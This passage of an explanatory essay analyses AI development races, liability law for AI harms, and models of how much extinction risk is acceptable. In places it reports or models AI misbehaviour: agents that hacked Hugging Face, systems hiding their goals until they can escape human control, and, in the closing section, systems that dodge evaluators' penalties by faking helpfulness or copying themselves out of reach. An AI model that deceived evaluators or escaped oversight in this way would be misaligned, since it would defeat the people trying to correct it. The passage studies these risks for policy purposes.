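| **Each of two safe teams** | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| **Safe team, unsafe rival** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe team, safe rival** | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| **Each of two unsafe teams** | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the risk *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent here. But developers in the model copy whoever earns more, which can favour the unsafe choice at much higher risks. If the risk is 60 percent and a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer earns 25.8 on average and an unsafe one 45.9. Against such a rival, a safe developer earns more only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, a range Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe conduct spreads even though both developers would do better if both were safe.

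In the part of the zone where the risk is below about 67 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a team gains by cutting safety even when its rival is careful. In the rest of the zone, a team with a careful rival does best to be careful too, so the two only need to trust each other. At a risk of 70 percent, for example, a team with a careful rival earns 51 by being careful and 45.7 by cutting safety.

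Trust may still fail to develop. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated 100 developers. When the risk was 75 percent, all the developers were cutting safety at once 81 percent of the time. When it was 90 percent, this almost never happened.

### Near and distant prizes

The prize dominates these results because it is large and can be won soon. If the race takes a million rounds instead of a hundred, the prize adds only about a hundredth of a point per round, so everyday income matters more. At a 60 percent risk, a team with a safe rival then averages 1.0 if it stays safe and 0.97 if it cuts safety.

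Reciprocity, the usual remedy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, also starts to work when the race is long. A team can play tit-for-tat, starting with a safe round, and lose almost nothing if its rival is unsafe in that round. This strategy does little in a short race, because one safe round lets an unsafe rival finish first and take the whole prize.

When the prize is distant, developers can even become so careful that they earn less. At a risk of 40 percent, two unsafe teams earn an average of 1.2 each and two safe teams 1.0, but reciprocating teams that start safely still spread. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator might then have to encourage risk-taking. But this comparison covers only the developers' earnings, so the model does not show that the public would gain from the extra risk.

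Developers' beliefs about how close human-level AI is may matter as much as how close it actually is. Han and colleagues warn that advertising it as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions.

### The number of rivals and what they know

More competitors make the dilemma zone wider. With *N* teams, the upper limit in the near race becomes

1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*)

where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. The limit rises from 78 percent with two teams to 94 percent with five and 98 percent with ten. In a larger group, it is more likely that at least one team cuts safety and wins.

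*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which teams choose how careful to be instead of being either safe or unsafe. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

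Suppose nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team wins anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at

safety level = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

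or at full safety if the result exceeds 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore lead to less safety. The table gives the risk of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No team's ability** | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| **Its own ability** | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
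| **Every team's ability** | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge increases the danger because teams can tell when cutting safety would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. However, when *μ* is high and each team knows only its own ability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

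Developers should not keep everything secret. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

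When there are many developers, the least cautious one may decide for everyone, even if all of them mean well. If ten developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 65 percent.

### How people behave in an experimental race

Real people do not respond to risk quite as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every further round. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied,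 up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

In Han and colleagues' near race, those three levels would fall below, inside and above the dilemma zone. Yet participants chose the unsafe option about as often at 60 percent as at 90, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Their opponent's previous move mattered much more. In the full statistical models, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90 percent.

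Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the 338 participants were not running companies. Still, the results suggest that warnings about danger may change developers' behaviour less than evidence that their rivals are being careful.

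### Why penalties and rewards can misfire

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a large enough fine removes the temptation to defect. Races are harder to regulate, according to Han, Santos and colleagues (2021), because the risk determines whether safe or unsafe development is better for the group. If the risk is 20 percent in the near race, two unsafe teams earn 61.6 each, and a fine that forced both to be safe would reduce this to 51.

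A regulator would therefore have to know the risk and how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions. Nobody has this data early in a technology's life, and by the time someone does, the technology may be too widespread to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Developers can also penalise one another, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) assumes that such a penalty slows both the unsafe team and the team that imposes it. A penalty severe enough to stop both teams makes safety spread throughout the dilemma zone, but whenever a team uses it, neither reaches the prize. Rewards avoid some of these problems. If careful teams share knowledge or staff, safe development becomes faster and nobody has to suppress useful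 risk-taking.

Another way around the missing data is to let developers choose whether to make a binding pledge. In Han, Lenaerts and colleagues' *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a pledge takes effect only if both teams make it, and only a team that breaks its pledge is penalised. If one team refuses, a team that was willing to pledge develops unsafely.

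The earnings in the near race show why this can work. At a risk of 60 percent, two teams that keep their pledges earn 51 each, while two that refuse to pledge earn 30.8 each. Breaking a pledge earns 61, so a penalty of slightly more than 10 per round is enough to make keeping it more profitable. At a risk of 20 percent, both teams earn more by refusing, and no regulator has to determine that they should be free to refuse. The arrangement still requires someone who can detect a broken pledge and impose the penalty.

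### Voluntary guidelines and the AI commons

Most ethical guidelines for AI set no penalty for violations. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, cite a survey that found at least 84 sets of such guidelines, and a study in which ethical codes had almost no effect on technology professionals. They explain why the guidelines have so little effect with a version of the collective-risk dilemma, in which members contribute by following a guideline and give up some of their own payoff to do so.

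As before, a contribution makes a difference only if it brings the group up to the threshold. Suppose at least half the group must follow the guideline, each member loses half of their resources on average if the group fails, and on average a quarter of the other members comply. In a group of two, following the guideline is worthwhile even if it uses 37 percent of a member's resources. In a group of 20, it is worthwhile only if it uses less than about 1 percent, because one member's choice rarely decides the outcome.

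LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend small groups, modest demands and voluntary membership, so that careful developers can find each other. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, because people cooperate more when they expect failure to have serious consequences. This could backfire in a race, because a warning that extremely powerful AI is close makes failure look worse but also makes the prize look larger and nearer.

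### Commercial reasons to be careful

Developers also lose money if their products fail. Customers want systems that do what they ask, and a scandal can drive them to a competitor. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes its strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and careful development succeeds commercially.

Anthropic's results give this some support. Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is winning the AI race and has been profitable for two quarters in a row. A reputation for caution is therefore compatible with commercial success. It is less clear that caution caused the success, since customers may simply have preferred Anthropic's models. Amodei now thinks that much more is needed than a company's own investment in safety, and warns that commercial incentives can produce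 a race to the bottom.

Customers mainly reward the kinds of safety they can see. They soon notice a program that makes mistakes every day, but may never see a rare, disastrous failure. They may also care only that a system is reliable for them, whatever it does to other people.

In the race model, customers may discover a team's unsafe conduct and stop buying its products for that round. This is a strong deterrent in a distant race, because most earnings come from everyday sales. In the near race, even certain discovery in every round is not enough to deter an unsafe team. At a risk of 60 percent, an unsafe team with a safe rival would still average 60 from the prize alone, compared with 51 for staying safe. Reputation would deter such a team only if discovery also threatened the prize, for example because investors withdrew or a government blocked the release.

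A company that is far ahead has more freedom to be safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's ability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70 percent risk of disaster if *e* is 1, and a 40 percent risk if *e* is 0.5. But a company may have to cut safety to get ahead. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, the winners made more unsafe choices on average than the losers.

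Another objection is that racing is a mistake even for a purely self-interested developer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma because they underestimate the risks and overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the model of Han and colleagues, whether racing is a mistake depends on the level of risk. A developer with a careful rival does best to be careful too if the risk is above 67 percent, but is still tempted to race if it is lower. Nobody has measured the risk well enough to know whether it exceeds that threshold, and developers who think it is low are the most likely to race.

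### The slowdown dispute of 2026

In September 2026, the heads of competing AI companies publicly supported slowing down. Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). According to Karpf, Elon Musk of SpaceX also responded favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls this a rare moment of agreement, but notes that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

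Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which made it difficult for the companies to coordinate on pace. Amodei wrote that doing so would need a waiver from the US government, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Both statements soon appeared in a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers used the companies' public statements to accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

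A pact to delay better products, like the one at issue in the suit, has the same structure as the pricing cartels that learning programs can form, since sellers cooperate and buyers get less. The pact harms the public if faster development mainly brings better products, but protects the public, including the subscribers, if faster development mainly brings danger.

The scope of an exemption matters for the same reason. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill with a narrow exemption for companies that share information about threats. AI companies also sought a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed this as an attempt to keep out competitors, and *How to Govern the Pacing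 of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all, particularly when the company asking for a slowdown is in the lead.

These critics could be right about the motive even if a slowdown would reduce the danger. A leader can be cautious more easily than its rivals can, and it gains the most if every developer keeps its current position. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer competitors mean less danger, so a barrier against newcomers could both lower the risk of disaster and raise prices. Legislation that applied to every developer would not depend on a private agreement. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for such legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

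Voluntary steps are weaker than the binding pledges in the model of Han and colleagues, which work because developers who break them are penalized. At a risk of 70 percent in the near race, a believable promise could be enough, since each developer wants to be careful if the other is. At 60 percent, a developer would still gain by breaking its promise, and it would face the same pressure from any rival that had never made one.

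## How losses shifted to the public change the choice of risk

Even a developer with no rivals may take risks that are bad for everyone else, because most of the losses from an AI disaster would fall on people who neither built nor bought the system. Economists call such losses external costs. A risk is socialised when its gains stay private and its possible losses fall on the public.

An organisation defects when it shifts its risks onto the public. Codreanu (2026), in *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, calls organisations "structural defectors" if they deploy AI without audit trails or clear accountability and leave users with the risk. The AI system bears no liability. In a 2023 US case, a lawyer relied on material a chatbot had made up, and the lawyer alone faced the consequences.

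### The judgment-proof problem

Courts can turn an external cost into an ordinary business cost by making a firm pay for the harm it causes. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. As Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were only $30,000.

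Suppose an AI firm is worth $50 billion and its new system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion loss. A $2 billion precaution would halve that chance.

| | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss without the precaution** | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Expected loss with the precaution** | $25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Saving from the precaution** | $25 billion | $0.25 billion |

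The firm does not buy the $2 billion precaution, even though it would save society more than 12 times that amount. The firm's own savings would cover the cost only if the firm were worth at least $400 billion.

The firm also has too strong an incentive to release the system. If the release earns it $10 billion and benefits nobody else, then on average the firm gains $9.5 billion and society loses $40 billion. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage.

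Nobody could sue after human extinction, so even a very rich firm would expect to pay no damages. Its owners would die too, which gives them a personal reason for caution. But each owner would weigh only their own life against a large private gain, unless they also cared about the other eight billion people.

Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that a legal cap on liability weakens incentives in the same way as limited assets. If the law capped the firm's liability at $10 billion, the precaution would save the firm only $0.05 billion. A public guarantee, under which the government pays all losses above the cap, would compensate the victims but leave the firm with the same weak incentive.

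### Strict liability

Under ordinary US negligence law, victims have to prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this is difficult because victims must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the harm, and courts do not count a decision not to build the system as such a step. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, adds that victims cannot get the evidence because it is held inside the developers' labs.

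Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can show it was careless. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares it to laws in many places that hold a tiger's owner responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. US courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because developers cannot fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure.

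Strict liability helps victims win in court, but they still cannot collect more than the firm owns. Shavell shows that strict liability can give a judgment-proof firm less reason to be careful than negligence law does. Suppose the precaution in the example cost only $0.4 billion and courts considered it reasonable care. Under negligence law, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing after a disaster. Taking it would save the firm the full $0.5 billion, so the firm would do so. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the firm only $0.25 billion, so the firm would not take it. Negligence law has this advantage only if courts know which precautions are reasonable, and with a new technology they may not.

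### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging firms for uninsurable disasters before they happen. When an AI system causes a small accident that could have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that reveals its hidden goals too early and does limited harm. A more sophisticated system might have served its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control.

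Suppose the precaution in the example also halves the chance of a near miss, and that courts could take everything the firm owns after one. If near misses and disasters never happen together, the precaution saves the firm

$0.25 billion + ½ × (chance of a near miss) × $50 billion

The saving reaches $2 billion when the chance of a near miss is 7 percent, seven times the chance of disaster. At 5 percent, it is $1.5 billion and the firm still refuses.

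The judgment-proof problem also limits near-miss damages. The firm would leave an expected $49.5 billion of disaster losses unpaid. If the chance of a near miss is 20 percent, a court would have to award about $250 billion after a near miss to charge the firm for all of those unpaid losses. That is five times what the firm owns.

Weil accepts that the method fails if developers expect few warning accidents. A firm might also prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely, so he would base the damages on how closely the two risks are linked. This is a serious problem with AI that can conceal its aims, because the most dangerous systems might cause the fewest near misses. Another obstacle is that US law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and has no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened, so Weil thinks new legislation is the likelier route.

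### Insurance, taxes and licences

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. If an insurer could cover the whole $5 trillion loss at a fair price, the premium would be $50 billion. Taking the precaution would cut the premium to $25 billion, so the firm would be willing to pay for it.

Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can check how careful the firm is. Otherwise, according to Shavell, it can make a firm less careful, because the firm no longer risks even its own assets. Insurers can also pay only so much, and one that promised $5 trillion without having it would be judgment-proof too. The law could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, but this would favour the largest companies and exclude firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case.

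A tax on the expected loss avoids these problems because the firm pays before any disaster, whether or not anyone would survive to sue. The government has to estimate the risk, but even a poor estimate may encourage cheap precautions. If the government put the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the tax would be $5 billion, and a firm that took the $2 billion precaution would halve its tax. However, the tax has to fall when a firm becomes safer. A flat tax on computing power might lead firms to build less AI without rewarding them for making it safer.

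A licensing authority can require the precaution even if the firm owns little, but regulators may not know what to require. Shavell adds that a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the remaining risk, so it has too much reason to go ahead. In the example, that risk would be an expected loss of $25 billion. Criminal penalties can deter managers who would risk a company's assets but not their own freedom, though prosecution and prison are costly for society.

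Companies can also escape strict rules by moving abroad. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's court judgments. He adds that liability has little effect on governments that use AI, because many have legal immunity and their officials respond more to politics than to damages. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) nevertheless argues that liability should lead AI governance. It replies to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who would use liability mainly to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation.

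### The law at the end of 2026

In the European Union, software, including AI, counts as a product from 9 December 2026, and its makers are liable for harm it causes, even without proof of fault. They can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put its version of the law to parliament.

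The new rules leave important gaps. They apply to defective products, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains, so victims still have to show a defect. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Recent incidents have also raised the question of who should pay for harm that AI agents cause during testing, before anyone has sold them, as Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced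 AI?*

In the best-known of these incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. It now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026). The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

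US states are moving in different directions on AI liability. California's 2025 AI safety law lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. It was still in committee in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The Future of Life Institute has published a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), which would impose strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most advanced models.

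Illinois considered a bill that would do nearly the opposite. It would protect developers from lawsuits over disasters if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Covered disasters include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). For a firm that met these conditions, the expected payment in the example would fall from $0.5 billion to nothing. OpenAI supported this bill in April 2026, while Anthropic backed an opposing one (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026).

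OpenAI's position seems to have changed after the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company asked California in August to strengthen its safety law. Stanciuc writes that Sam Altman has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

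The Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who will pay (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Such a law could therefore replace stricter state rules as well as weaker ones.

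Some insurers are also trying to avoid AI losses through exclusions, clauses that remove particular kinds of loss from a policy. In October, Insurance Journal reported a warning from the head of the insurance broker Marsh that such exclusions could create uncertainty. An exclusion protects the insurer, but if the firm that caused the harm cannot pay, the victims bear the loss.

### How much risk a planner would accept

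Even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would take risks whose benefits were greater than the expected harm. The economist Charles Jones applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). He asks how much risk of extinction a planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would accept for faster growth.

In his simplest model, advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* while causing a risk of extinction *δ* each year. If people use it for *T* years, humanity survives with probability exp(−*δT*). At 1 percent a year for 40 years, the probability is 67 percent. The planner should continue as long as

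*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss from using AI for another year, and the right side is the gain from growth. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and need extra consumption less. The planner stops using AI when *v* reaches *g*/*δ*.

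How soon that happens depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, but at 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling. The table shows the planner's choice if AI raises growth to 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent a year.

| *γ* | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
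|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

In each row, the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. But if the risk is 2 percent a year, *g*/*δ* is 5, below today's *v* of 6, so the planner should not use AI at all. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows how sensitive the answer is, not what anyone should do.

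External costs could change this choice greatly. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 2 percent a year, but the decision maker gets the full benefit of AI and counts only half the risk. With *γ* at 1, the decision maker would use AI for 40 years, with a 55 percent chance of extinction, while the planner would not use it at all.

Jones also considers a single gamble that humanity either survives or does not. The next table shows the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

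| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because AI that extends lives reduces one risk of death while adding another.

### Consent, future generations and other objections

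Jones's planner makes one decision for everybody. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". In practice, developers decide to take the risk, and as Weil observes, most of it falls on people who have no choice. People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. In Jones's model, the poor should accept more than the rich because they gain more from extra consumption. A planner can add up these preferences, but that is not the same as asking people, and nobody can opt out of extinction or be compensated for it.

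Supporters of rapid development reasonably reply that if AI would cure fatal diseases, stopping would also cost lives, and the people who died would not have consented to that either. But they assume that the cures require the dangerous systems and cannot wait. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out spending on safety and the option of delaying AI until it is less dangerous. Houlden extends *The AI Dilemma* to include a pause and finds that pausing is best under some assumptions.

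Future generations also complicate the calculation. In Jones's simplest model, the number of people and the weight given to the future cancel out because they multiply the gains and losses equally, but in the single gamble, the weight given to the future changes the acceptable risk. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would live longer.

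Many people who care about future generations would reject that second result. The planner accepts a high chance that nobody will be born in exchange for longer lives for those who are born. Jones notes that his model does not distinguish between a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 percent of the population. An individual has the same chance of dying in either case, but humanity could recover from the second.

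The model also covers survival only in the narrow sense, so a future in which AI kept people rich and long-lived but powerless would count as a complete success. A planner who valued people's power over their future would accept less risk wherever AI threatened that power.

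## Whether cooperation comes soon enough for people to survive

Jones's planner can stop using AI once the risk gets too high. If nobody can stop it, people's survival depends on how the AI systems behave and how many there come to be. In the second half of their model, Lo and Zhao ask whether competition among machines favours enough help to sustain the human population. For many plausible parameter values it does not, so people could die out even while machines continue to help them.

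### The aligned share people need

In the model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster and self-serving activity makes it grow more slowly:

human growth rate = *n* + *E* × (*f* × *b* − (1 − *f*) × *d*)

Here *n* is the growth rate without AI, and *f* is the aligned share, the fraction of AI activity that helps people. *b* is the benefit of helpful activity, and *d* is the harm of self-serving activity. *E* is AI's influence, which rises with the number of machines per person. The table shows human growth per generation when *n* is 2 percent and *b* and *d* are both 10 percent.

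| AI's influence (*E*) | Aligned share 15% | Aligned share 50% | Aligned share 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| 0.1 | +1.3% | +2% | +2.2% |
| 0.5 | −1.5% | +2% | +3% |
| 1 | −5% | +2% | +4% |

With an aligned share of 15 percent, the human population grows while AI is rare but shrinks once AI is common. Early growth therefore doesn't show that machines help enough to sustain the population.

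The share people need is the one at which growth stays above zero however common AI becomes:

required share = (*d* − *n*/*E*_max)/(*b* + *d*)

*E*_max is the upper limit of AI's influence. If it is 1, the required share in the example is 40 percent. If there is no limit, the second term disappears and the required share is 50 percent.

Competition may favour much less help, only about 15 percent if there is one shock in 50 cycles, helping carries a 10 percent penalty, judgement is perfect, and machines are 5 percent as good at restoring themselves as people are. In this case, people decline once AI can outgrow them without their help.

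That last condition is easy to meet in the model. If self-serving machines each leave 1.5 offspring in a normal cycle and 0.5 after a shock, with one shock every 20 cycles, their number typically multiplies about 40 million times in a human generation of 50 cycles. Real machines would run out of chips and electricity long before that, but the model sets no such limit.

In this example, restoring helpful machines after shocks cannot close the gap, because it raises the favoured share to only 20 percent even with perfect judgement and complete dependence. Rewards in normal times can close it, since a reward of slightly more than 6 percent of a machine's normal earnings would raise the favoured share from 15 to 50 percent.

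The required share of aligned machines also depends on how harmful self-serving machines are. If the harm one self-serving machine does is less than about 18 percent of the good one helpful machine does, an aligned share of 15 percent is enough. If the harm is twice the good, people need 67 percent. Nobody has measured the harm or the good.

Lo and Zhao compared the favoured share with the required share in 400,000 random combinations of values, with required shares between 10 and 90 percent and machines that could not restore themselves. The favoured share was high enough in 2.4 percent of the combinations. More frequent shocks, more accurate judgement, a smaller sacrifice by helpers and a lower required share each raised this to between 5.5 and 20.1 percent, and together they raised it to 99.7 percent. A reward worth 20 percent of normal earnings raised the original 2.4 percent to 36.4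 percent. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and do not estimate the chance that humanity survives.

### The race between the two populations

A larger human population may be able to repair more machines, which gives machines more reason to help people. That help lets the population grow, while a shrinking population has the opposite effect. Lo and Zhao simulated this feedback for repairs such as software patches, which can serve every machine at once. In their simulation, people needed an aligned share of 32 percent. The table uses the simulation's values to calculate the share that competition favours.

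| People's restoration capacity compared with the machines' own | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1% |
| 4 times | 25% |
| 6 times | 32.5% |
| 10 times | 39% |

People therefore had to reach nearly six times the machines' capacity before AI became common enough to make the human population shrink. In one run, five shocks hit the machines during the first human generation, which gave the human population time to grow. The aligned share passed 32 percent in the fourth generation, and from then on each population's growth supported the other's.

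Another run began with the same populations, but only one shock hit during the first generation. The machines multiplied faster, and their influence turned human growth negative before the aligned share was high enough. As the human population shrank, people's help became less valuable, so machines helped them less and the decline continued.

In 52 percent of 1,000 runs from this starting point, people reached the required share within ten human generations, or 250 to 300 years. Only the timing of the shocks differed between runs. In the model, early AI failures can save people by slowing the machines' growth.

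There is no such race if machines have to share scarce human help, because each machine then gets less help as their numbers grow. If AI can also outgrow people without help, and purely self-serving AI would make the human population decline, that population falls towards zero whatever the order of the shocks. The same happens if everyone benefits equally from helpful machines, because people then stop making the effort to judge them.

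### Why fully dependent AI cannot eliminate people

The outcome changes if machines cannot restore themselves at all. In another of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people have a targeting accuracy of 80 percent, which leads to an aligned share of 20 percent, again below the required 32 percent. The machines multiply and people decline. But a smaller human population can repair fewer machines, so each new shock destroys more of the machine population. The machines' influence collapses, people recover, and the machines start to multiply again.

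In the model, this dependence prevents the human population from falling to zero. If people could no longer repair anything, the next shock would eliminate AI. With a 2 percent chance of a shock per cycle and 50 cycles per human generation, AI would have about a 64 percent chance of being eliminated within one generation.

Butler was partly right. Dependence can protect people even when it doesn't make machines kind enough. But the model overstates this protection because it lets a population recover after shrinking to a tiny fraction of its size. A real population that small could die out from disease or a few bad harvests.

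### Why harsher penalties can backfire

While people still decide which systems get copied, they can penalise self-serving ones directly, for example by restricting their deployment. In the model, the penalty is the fraction of offspring a system loses when evaluators judge it self-serving. If evaluators never made mistakes and nobody could deceive them, any penalty larger than what a system loses by helping would work.

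Lo and Zhao add two ways for a system to avoid the penalty. It can fake good behaviour, or it can escape by copying itself to a place evaluators don't control. In their example, helping reduces a system's offspring by 10 percent, faking by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that neither fake nor escape. The table shows offspring as a percentage of what a self-serving system would leave without a penalty.

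| Penalty | Self-serving | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **91** | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| 30% | 73 | **87** | 85 | 80 |
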